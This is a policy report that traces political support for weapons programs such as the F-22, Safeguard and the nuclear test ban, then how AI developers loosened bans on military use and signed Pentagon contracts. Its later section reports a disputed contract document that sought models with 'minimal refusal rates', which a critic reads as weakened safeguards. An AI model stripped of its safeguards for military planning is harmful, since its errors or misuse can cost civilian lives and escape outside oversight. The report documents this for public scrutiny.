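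The F-22's opponents had advantages that Carter lacked. The leaders of both parties on the main Senate committee supported them, and the F-35 gave the Air Force another fighter to buy. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, built both planes, so it would keep the Air Force as a customer without the F-22. A subcontractor with no part in the F-35 had more reason to fight for the F-22 but less influence.

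Presidents Bush and Obama both wanted to end production of the F-22 fighter, but Congress kept buying it under Bush. Obama threatened a veto, which made the plane's supporters choose between seven more fighters and an entire $680 billion defense bill.

### A missile defense that a treaty stopped

Safeguard was Richard Nixon's plan to build 14 interceptor missile sites to protect American missile silos and bomber bases. Opponents doubted that it would work and saw it as a test of whether military or civilian needs came first.

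The Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment of an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system by 10 votes to 7. The University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment* (1969) summarizes a report from the Canadian ambassador, who noted that the committee's minority would formally oppose a major defense system, which most commentators could not remember happening before. He predicted a Senate vote of perhaps 51 to 49.

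He was very close. On August 6, 1969, the Senate voted three times:

- Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, proposed to bar all money for Safeguard, even for research. She lost by 11 to 89, according to Voteview.
- She then offered a version that still stopped Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defenses. Voteview records a 50–50 tie. A tie defeats an amendment, so Vice President Spiro Agnew didn't need to vote against it, but he did anyway, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reported.
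- John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, and Philip Hart, a Democrat, wanted to permit research on Safeguard and forbid deployment. They lost by 49 to 51 in Voteview's record.

A year later Cooper tried to remove $322.2 million for additional sites. He lost by 47 to 52, according to Voteview.

These votes are weak evidence about whether jobs protect weapons programs, because Safeguard was new and few factories depended on it yet. Nixon had put his authority behind it, and many senators believed the Soviet threat was real. Presidential support and fear of an enemy can evidently save a program before it has built much of a constituency.

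Two and a half years of negotiations with the Soviet Union restricted the Safeguard missile defense system after senators had failed to do so. On May 26, 1972, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Lang (2017) recounts in *SMDC History*, an Army history. The treaty tightly limited missile defenses on both sides. The Army finished only one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. It became fully operational in October 1975, and the Army shut it down in February 1976. Because Nixon had fought for Safeguard before signing the treaty, the system's supporters in his own party had little room to object.

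The treaty also weakened the main argument for building Safeguard, which was that the Soviets might build a defense of their own, because they had now accepted limits too. No similar agreement limited the F-22 or the B-1, and Carter's critics complained that he had given up the B-1 and gotten nothing from Moscow in return.

### Nuclear tests and the weapons laboratories

A ban on nuclear tests is the nearest historical parallel to a halt, because existing weapons remain but their designers can't test new ones. The American designers work at two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Test explosions were central to their profession, so a ban would affect them more deeply than losing one contract affects an aircraft company.

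Livermore maintained that putting an existing warhead on a new missile made a nuclear test "extremely important", to check both the new packaging and the new batch of warheads. This argument was useful to opponents of a complete test ban, and the Heritage Foundation's *New Study Fails to Resolve Differences over Risks to U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* quotes it. The laboratories may well have been right about the engineering, but they also had a great deal to lose from a ban, and very few senators could check a warhead's reliability for themselves. Eisenhower's warning about a scientific-technological elite concerned this kind of influence.

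Most American presidents sought limits on nuclear testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. The next month, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), President George H. W. Bush signed strict limits into law. Congress had put them in a spending bill for energy and water projects, so Bush could have rejected them only by vetoing the whole bill. The Soviet Union had dissolved the previous December, which made tests of new warheads much harder to justify.

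The government then created the Stockpile Stewardship Program, under which the laboratories maintain aging warheads using computer simulations, inspections and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. People often describe the program as what the Clinton administration gave the laboratories in exchange for their assent to a test ban treaty, and its funding is consistent with that description. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, put the annual cost at $4.5 billion, plus $1.5 billion for waste management. It compared this $6 billion total with a Cold War average of $3.7 billion in the same dollars, also including waste management. By those figures, the weapons complex received over 60 percent more money after it stopped testing.

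Such spending doesn't prove there was a bargain, because a government that gave up testing and kept its weapons would have needed another way to check them, whatever the laboratories thought of the treaty. But the program did give scientists other work. In 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the program would let the laboratories design advanced new weapons without testing. The Energy Department disputed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997).

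Some members of Congress still listened to the laboratories. Before the Senate considered the treaty, Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona sent written questions about it to the directors of both laboratories, and their replies appear in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, which the United States had signed three years earlier. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present, so just over a third can block it. Senators also disagreed about whether the United States could detect small foreign tests, and the two parties were on bad terms, so it is hard to say how many votes the laboratories' doubts changed.

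The United States nevertheless did not resume testing. Twenty years after the last explosion, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the country could keep its stockpile safe and reliable. It reported that stewardship had achieved major successes but had notable problems maintaining its staff and facilities. Congress gave nuclear weapons activities $7.214 billion in fiscal year 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service.

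The laboratories' constituency helped prevent, or at least failed to support, a permanent international ban on nuclear test explosions, yet it lived for decades under a domestic one. The laboratories' staff could manage without the explosions as long as Congress paid the laboratories well for other work. Even so, the National Research Council notes that around 1999 the laboratories were struggling to keep their best technical people, partly because private companies offered attractive careers and partly because the weapons program's future was uncertain.

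### Contracts and votes across many cases

Famous fights over weapons programs are a poor sample because people rarely write about cancelled programs that no one in Congress defended. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of members and votes at once. Contracts may change how members vote, or the Pentagon may send contracts to the constituencies of members who already vote for defense. The two effects look alike from outside, and the studies try to separate them.

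The effect of local defense jobs on a legislator's votes is difficult to separate from other explanations. Suppose a shipbuilding town elects a representative who votes for every ship. The yard's jobs may have influenced his votes. The town may also be full of veterans who want a larger Navy and would elect such a person even if the yard closed. Or he may have joined a defense committee and helped the yard win its orders.

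Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied whether powerful members of Congress attract military contracts to their districts. Few of these studies, which include Kenneth Mayer's 1991 book on the political economy of defense contracting, find that committee seats or seniority matter much. This is evidence against the view that contracts are mainly rewards for useful votes, because the most useful members should then have received noticeably more of them.

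One reason may be that the studies tend to track prime contracts and miss subcontracted work, such as the wings built in Nashville. Members of Congress can't easily tell the Pentagon which company should be the prime contractor, but they have much more influence over subcontractors, who do about half of the work, according to a book summary from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank.

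The contractors and the services can also spread subcontracts themselves. Air Force leaders named seven suppliers for the B-21, the stealth bomber that followed the B-2, at a press conference, although the program was classified. In *Business as Usual*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argues that the Air Force was designing the program to have broad political support across many states and districts. This could be true, but the Air Force could also have chosen the seven because they make good parts.

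The evidence that contracts influence legislators' votes has become somewhat stronger. In *The American Warfare State*, the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe notes that many case studies describe legislators fighting for local weapons programs, but most quantitative research found much less of this. Thorpe thought earlier scholars had missed an important group, members whose districts depend heavily on defense work. A missile plant in Los Angeles is one employer among thousands, while the same plant in rural Alabama may support the whole county.

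The book therefore combines the number of defense facilities in each House district with a measure of how thinly populated the district is. Thorpe compares the result with members' votes on military spending, arms sales, defense cuts and controversial weapons. The book's online appendix lists the districts that rank as economically reliant in 2005–2006, including Alaska's single statewide district, with 13 facilities, and one in northern Alabama, with 17. Some of the reliant districts had Republican representatives and others had Democrats.

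In a 2014 University of Washington interview, *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State*, Thorpe says that districts with less diverse economies depend disproportionately on the defense money they receive, and that their members of Congress support military spending most consistently. She compares them to members from farming, oil or automobile districts, who also support their local industry. Defense facilities were not always in such districts. According to Thorpe's *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (2016), military investment since the Second World War has stimulated regions that now mostly vote Republican.

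The finding is plausible, but the data have limits. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for defense spending averaged 0.41 among Democratic members and 0.88 among Republican members, according to the online appendix to *The American Warfare State*. Most Republicans were already near the top, so a local factory could hardly raise their support. Nearly all the very densely populated districts were Democratic, so comparing them with sparsely populated ones partly compares different kinds of voters, even after adjusting for party.

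Voters' opinions are another possible explanation for votes attributed to contracts. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Larry Bartels examined how district opinion affected House votes during Reagan's military buildup. The public had become more worried about Soviet power by 1980, so a representative who switched to supporting the B-1 bomber may have been responding to worried voters, who would have wanted the same vote as contractors in his district.

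The studies give modest support to the theory. Defense money probably makes some members of Congress more reliable supporters, especially where other jobs are scarce. But the studies fall far short of showing that contracts decide whether a given weapon survives.

### Why factories stayed open after the Cold War

Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that too few weapons factories closed after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Pentagon had ordered many weapons to counter the Soviets, so many factories should have closed if contracts depended only on threats.

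The article *Eliminating Excess Defense Production*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that contractors still employed almost 600,000 more people than at the Cold War low of 1976, although the military had cut its uniformed and civilian staff substantially. Lockheed Martin, the product of several mergers, still had aircraft lines open in California, Texas and Georgia, even though politicians pointed to the industry's mergers as proof that it was shrinking.

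In *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (1999), Gholz and Sapolsky blamed "Congress's pork barrel instincts" for the surplus, since they saw no security need for it. In *Defense Monopoly*, they argued that the market would not fix the problem because the large firms had enough political leverage to prevent it. Kurth's follow-on imperative suggests much the same.

The 1976 comparison is weaker than it looks because that year was the bottom of the post-Vietnam decline, so almost any later figure would be higher. More complicated weapons may also need more engineers per unit. But three aircraft lines in three large states are hard to explain by engineering alone.

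Reagan had planned 132 stealth bombers, but the Air Force received only 21. Buying fewer planes more slowly saved a lot of money without closing the program at once, which satisfied both the people who wanted cuts and those who wanted the factory kept open. A constituency that can't protect the number of weapons may still keep the production line open, and the line can then take new orders if the politics changes.

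Gholz and Sapolsky proposed that the government buy out and close the excess capacity, and arrange what they called a "private arsenal system" for the rest. In a later article, they accepted that a few skills, such as making torpedoes or radar-evading coatings, need subsidies because no commercial customer wants them, and asked for grants to retrain other workers. They wrote that most of the old production lines finally seemed to have ended, after politics and fear of a new Cold War had kept them going for years. If the government kept a factory open out of that fear, it did so at least partly as insurance.

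### What helped a program survive, and what stopped it

A wide spread of contracts was not enough in any of these fights to save a weapon from a president prepared to use his authority against it. Carter won on the B-1 by three votes in the House, and Obama won comfortably on the F-22. Nixon saved Safeguard and later traded it away. A president who merely preferred to end a program, as Bush did with the F-22, could not count on Congress to agree.

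A constituency can make canceling a weapons program so politically damaging that a president decides to leave it alone, and to an observer the president would seem to have liked the weapon. The record of open fights over cancellations therefore probably understates the influence of contractors and their allies.

Weapons programs were easier to end when a substitute was available. Carter had the cruise missile when he canceled the B-1 bomber, and the Air Force was getting the F-35 when F-22 production ended. When nuclear testing stopped, the weapons laboratories got stockpile stewardship, a large new program without nuclear explosions. Each substitute gave officials a response to officers who said they had a mission to perform, and the F-35 and stewardship programs also kept many of the same people employed. A program should be much harder to end if its staff have no other work and its military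 users see no other way of doing their job.

Changes in the threat helped some weapons programs and hurt others. Events in Afghanistan and Iran helped to bring back the B-1, while the Soviet collapse led to cuts in the stealth bomber program and made it easier to stop nuclear testing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty changed the threat by agreement. It is the most encouraging case in the record for anyone who wants to stop a weapon that a rival is also building, although the Safeguard missile defense program was still young when the two governments signed.

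Voting rules also affect whether a program survives. A program that needs money every year can lose to a simple majority, or to a president with enough allies to uphold a veto. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so defenders of nuclear testing needed far fewer votes to block the test ban treaty in 1999 than defenders of the F-22 needed to keep it funded ten years later. Congress had already stopped the tests by ordinary law, which is easier to pass than a treaty but also easier for a later Congress to repeal.

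Canceling a weapons program may not end it. Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber ended production funding but left the aircraft, the design and the officers who wanted it in place, and it lasted only until voters replaced him. The limits on nuclear testing lasted much longer, though the laboratories kept their buildings, budgets and many of their designers and could have resumed testing if a president and Congress had told them to.

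## How company rules came to permit military use

A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. If the policy forbids military use, a Pentagon office can't openly buy the model, and nobody can build a budget, program or career around it. Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to allow military use. At Google in 2018, employees had a large part in the company's decision.

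### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017. It wanted software to help analysts search the video from its 1,100 drones, so that it could better target air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract that September through a Virginia company, ECS Federal, and reporters revealed the deal the following March. According to The Intercept (2018), Google executives played it down as a $9 million contract, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

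About 4,000 employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*), and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would finish the contract in March 2019 and not renew it. Accounts differ on what else she promised. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes an email telling the signers that she had said Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts", but The Intercept's sources said that Google had made no commitment to avoid other military AI work.

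Six days later, under pressure from the protest, Google published a set of AI principles (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same post, however, it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

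### Four changes in thirteen months

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new policy prohibits users from harming themselves or others and gives "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer mentions "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

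OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer policy with principles that were easy to remember. Its spokesperson then said it hoped to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement quoted by Verdict, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses covered this work. Even if it was, OpenAI could have solved the problem by adding an exception for cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies technology and war, noted that the new wording leaves OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it does not develop weapons, narrowly defined.

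In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its rules so that carefully selected government agencies could use its model, Claude, for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* gives the examples of fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. These agencies still could not use Claude to design or use weapons, spread disinformation, censor people or carry out malicious cyber operations. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because governments have "unique needs, missions, and legal authorities".

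Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the company discretion to adjust its restrictions for a government agency if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic considers the agency's legal powers, its independent oversight and its willingness to keep talking to the company. As of March 2026, the page still limited this policy to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model might be. It also listed domestic surveillance among the uses that stay banned. Gizmodo contrasted Anthropic's surveillance rule with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might not rule out monitoring that the law authorizes.

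Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and run them on their own computers, but the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On November 4, 2024, Meta approved Llama for US defense agencies and their contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). NDTV reports that Meta made the same offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

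Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024). He wrote that Meta was an American company that wanted to contribute to the safety of the country and its allies. He also expected the world to settle on one open-source standard for AI, and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. Meta didn't repeal its ban on military use, which also appears in its later *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a government agency can write to Meta about a prohibited use and Meta decides case by case, so the Brazilian army, for example, would still need permission.

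Google dropped its weapons pledge on February 4, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the updated principles omitted the earlier wording on weapons and surveillance, and Google's *AI Principles* no longer list applications that the company will not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gives two reasons: AI has become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and there is a global competition for leadership in which "democracies should lead".

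Google kept its promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also kept its 2018 test that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its risks. In 2018, Google had ruled out weapons regardless of their benefits, but a weapon could now pass the test.

All four companies changed their rules before the Pentagon signed its July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so those contracts can't have caused the changes, though the hope of such contracts may have. None of the companies gave revenue as a reason, but Google's forecast for Project Maven shows that its managers had considered years earlier how much money military work could bring in.

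### From the company's policy to the contract

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to take decisions about military use away from AI developers. In a memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), this means a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general.

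Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, forbids customers to use its model to track individuals. The Army wants to follow the phones of truck drivers near a fuel depot abroad. Under its usage policy, Larkfield decides whether this counts as tracking and can refuse. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the Army's lawyers decide whether the law permits it. If Larkfield thinks they are wrong, it can complain or go to court, but it can no longer use its own rules as grounds for refusing a lawful use.

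The clause also changes how the parties can revise the limits. A developer can quickly rewrite its own usage policy, as OpenAI did, but it needs the Pentagon's agreement to change a contract. This makes it harder for the developer to add a restriction later and for the Pentagon to remove one it has accepted.

The memorandum did not include the text of the clause, so people could interpret it in different ways. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who feared that the clause might let contractors use the Pentagon's intelligence data for any lawful purpose. Hegseth probably meant only the government's use of the models, because his preceding sentence concerns limits on military use.

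On February 23 xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for "all lawful uses", according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. Anthropic refused such terms unless they excluded surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also announced three red lines: the system may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

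The contract is less strict than the red line on weapons. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this sentence prohibits nothing if none of them requires it.

OpenAI therefore relies partly on how it delivers the model. The model runs only in data centers, so the Pentagon can't install it on a drone or missile. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that can flag forbidden uses, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government's users. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. OpenAI can enforce its limits much better this way than through a usage policy alone. But a drone with a reliable data link could still, in principle, take instructions from a model running in a data center.

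OpenAI also says that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but not for the law, regulation and policy that require human control. Other parts of the contract may settle the matter.

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement on March 2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that he had rushed the original agreement and that it made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate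 agreement.

The military may not conduct surveillance on US citizens, but it may analyze commercial data about them. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyze such data in bulk, such as location and web data. The original phrase "all lawful purposes" might therefore have allowed much of what an ordinary person would call surveillance. The amendment prohibits most of this, but the Pentagon could still argue that a particular use was unintentional or that the data did not identify anyone.

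OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. The Pentagon later announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* says the other seven presumably accepted OpenAI's terms. It also reports that some legal experts doubt OpenAI's red lines mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo.

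### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A usage policy and a contract govern what people may do with a model. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and a permissive contract is of limited use to a military planner if the model keeps refusing. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained a document called P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. It lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a separate document, signed by both parties on February 6, 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to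 a version of P00003, but it is disputed whether that was the version The Intercept obtained.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft. According to OpenAI, it rejected the phrase and the Pentagon took it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

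The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, without saying when. The February 27 contract still has a heading for work on "Mission Models", but the Pentagon blacked out all the text beneath it. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

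OpenAI's account is plausible, since government offices do mix up drafts and final copies, but the lawyer's first answer is evidence against it. Neither side has released the signed text. On either account, somebody at the Pentagon wanted such a model enough to put it in a contract document.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that discusses lawful military work but refuses requests such as help planning an illegal attack on civilians. The document does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing. OpenAI says it does not provide models with their "guardrails off".

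### Who should set the limits

The main argument for "any lawful use" is that elected governments should control their armies. Nobody elects the people who write OpenAI's usage policy. Khlaaf, who criticizes these deals, shares some of this concern and called it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

But many uses are lawful only because Congress has never considered them, and some of the existing limits are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change without a vote. In the same January memorandum, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. If OpenAI is right that its contract fixes the current rules, the contract gives some protection against such changes. *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI* argues that Congress should write the limits on mass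 surveillance and autonomous weapons. This seems a better conclusion from the argument about democracy, though Congress may be slow to act, and someone else has to set the limits until it does.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also argue that democracies need good models because their rivals are adopting AI. Khlaaf objected in 2024 that language models made too many errors for war and would lead to more civilian casualties. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, had said a few months earlier that most available AI was not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Models have improved greatly since, so these objections are weaker now, although even a rare error can kill people when a model helps choose targets.

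A bigger problem is that a company can help its country's army and still refuse to build weapons, as Google promised to do in 2018. The argument about rivals can also be used to oppose a halt, but it then rests on a belief about security rather than a stake in defense contracts.

OpenAI also suggests that a company can do more good by working with the Pentagon. It said it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the developers, and it expects to join a Pentagon working group on AI and privacy. The March amendment is the best evidence for this view, because OpenAI got stricter terms three days after signing. But the dispute was very public by then, and outside criticism may have helped as much as OpenAI's position as a supplier. A supplier's influence also depends on how easily the customer can replace it, and the Pentagon already had xAI as an alternative.

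Critics reply that outsiders can't check any of these limits. Meta can't see what people do with Llama after they download it. OpenAI can see more, but to enforce its terms it would have to accuse an important customer of misconduct and perhaps give up the contract. OpenAI employees with security clearances couldn't freely tell the public about a classified use. Defenders of the new rules can answer that the old ones were hardly better enforced. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce its military ban, and by January 2024 US military personnel seemed to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

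Employees can hold their company to a ban even if it is poorly enforced. The Google protest succeeded under favorable conditions. The signers were a few thousand people in one company, and by Olson's logic such a group can organize much more easily than the general public. They had learned about the contract from the press, and their managers could let it expire. If a company has agreed to "any lawful use", an employee who objects to one use has to persuade the company to renegotiate the contract or leave it entirely. If the use is classified, the employee may never hear of it.

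Nobody elected the engineers either, so one can question why a few thousand of them should decide what an army may buy. Google's staff could keep only Google out of Project Maven, and the Pentagon was free to find another contractor. Employees can still refuse an assignment or resign, which should worry a developer whose best researchers are hard to replace.

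## The contracts and partnerships

A developer that had just dropped its ban on military use still lacked most of what a defense supplier needs, including government-approved data centers for secret work, employees with security clearances, and salespeople who know which offices still have money to spend late in the fiscal year. Cloud providers and defense contractors already had all of these, so frontier models first reached military users through those companies' contracts. The developers received large Pentagon awards of their own in the summer of 2025.

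The table lists the main deals in order. The fifth column gives obligations, because figures for actual payments are not public.

| Date | Parties | Vehicle | Ceiling | Known obligations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon Web Services | Commercial partnership | None | Unknown | Claude in secure government systems |
| Dec. 2024 | OpenAI, Anduril | Commercial partnership | None | Unknown | Defense against drones |
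| June 2025 | CDAO, OpenAI | Other transaction agreement | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 | Prototypes for military and office work |
| July 2025 | CDAO with Anthropic, Google and xAI | Three prototype agreements | $200 million each | Unknown | The same |
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | General Services Administration with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Government-wide price offers | None | About $1 or less per agency | Office work in civilian agencies |
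| Oct. 2025 | US Cyber Command, OpenAI | Other transaction agreement | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | "AI platform training" |
| Feb. 2026 | Pentagon, OpenAI | Amendment to the 2025 agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Use on classified networks |
| May 2026 | Pentagon and eight companies | Separate agreements | Unknown | Unknown | Use on classified networks |

### Into classified work through other companies

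Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept (2024). OpenAI's usage policy banned military use at the time. The Pentagon already bought cloud computing from Microsoft under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability program, so an office could get an OpenAI model as part of its computing order. US Africa Command later asked to buy Microsoft's Azure cloud services, including OpenAI software, without considering other vendors, because it believed only Azure met its needs. Microsoft is the contractor in such a purchase, and OpenAI's name need not appear in the record.

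In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government environments, R&D World reports. Amazon supplied the data centers, Palantir supplied data-analysis software that defense and intelligence staff already used, and Anthropic supplied the model. An agency with a Palantir contract could therefore start using Claude without first seeking competing bids for a language model.

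OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril a month later. Anduril makes systems that detect and stop hostile drones. The two companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats so that operators could assess approaching aircraft faster. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, which mattered because its policy still prohibited developing weapons. Even so, the work was closer to combat than most of what an analyst would ask of Claude, such as summarizing reports, because a model that helps identify attacking drones is part of an air defense system.

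The developers also made government versions of their products, some of which differ from the public version mainly in where they run. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in January 2025, is a customized ChatGPT that can run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government and offered custom models for national security. According to its announcement, it was already deploying models at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, two of which had worried about the test ban treaty. In July xAI launched Grok for Government, which agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency.

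Anthropic changed the model itself, introducing Claude Gov in June 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* describes it as a set of models for defense uses from operational planning to intelligence analysis. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that Claude Gov handled classified material better than the public version but could still refuse requests. He also says that separate software monitored for misuse and that Anthropic's engineers helped run the system. He relied partly on private sources and had not seen the contract, so his account is weaker evidence than the published contract would be.

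Accounts also differ on how Claude reached classified networks. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract provided for classified use, and that the military also had access through a Palantir contract. TechSpot reports that Claude reached the networks largely through Palantir's Maven platform. The Intercept writes that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a later amendment that would have allowed classified deployment. These accounts are compatible if Claude first reached the networks through Palantir's contract and the Pentagon then wanted its own agreement to deploy it there.

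### Nearly free software for civilian agencies

In August and September 2025 the GSA announced offers to federal agencies at token prices. OpenAI and Anthropic each asked for $1, Google for 47 cents per agency and xAI for 42 cents. The prices were temporary, and the companies plainly did not expect to make money from them.

OpenAI has since extended the arrangement through a multi-year agreement with the GSA. The company waives the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves its usage charges. It offers the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. More than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. If a million of them paid the normal license fee, OpenAI would collect $180 million a year, close to the ceiling of its two-year Pentagon award.

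OpenAI's stated reason is that public servants should help shape how government uses AI and need access to good tools to do so. There is also a commercial reason, since people who learn one company's product tend to keep using it, and an agency whose staff use it heavily will still pay for some of that usage.

Offers like these give many employees access but add little to agency budgets. An agency that pays nothing for its licenses has no line in its appropriation to defend, and no office whose existence depends on the purchase. If OpenAI ended the discount, the agency would have to ask Congress for money or take the tool away, and it would learn how many employees cared enough to complain.

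### The four awards of 2025

The CDAO announced OpenAI's award in June 2025 and the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. According to CDAO (2025), each has a ceiling of $200 million and pays for "agentic AI workflows". An AI agent can carry out several steps by itself, such as finding a form, filling it in from a database and sending it to the right office.

The Pentagon's notice of the OpenAI award mentions both warfighting and "enterprise" work, meaning ordinary administration. OpenAI's post, as R&D World quotes it, emphasized the administrative work. Google said it would supply AI agents, access to its data centers in the continental United States, and its Tensor Processing Units, which are chips for training AI models. So the Pentagon was buying computing power as well as models, at least from Google.

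Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the four awards would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, which was not guaranteed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database entry for OpenAI's award, shows that the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 on signing, or 1 percent of the announced value. The obligated amount had risen by one dollar by the end of March 2026, nine months after the award. The original term was about a year, and the Pentagon later extended it to June 15, 2027.

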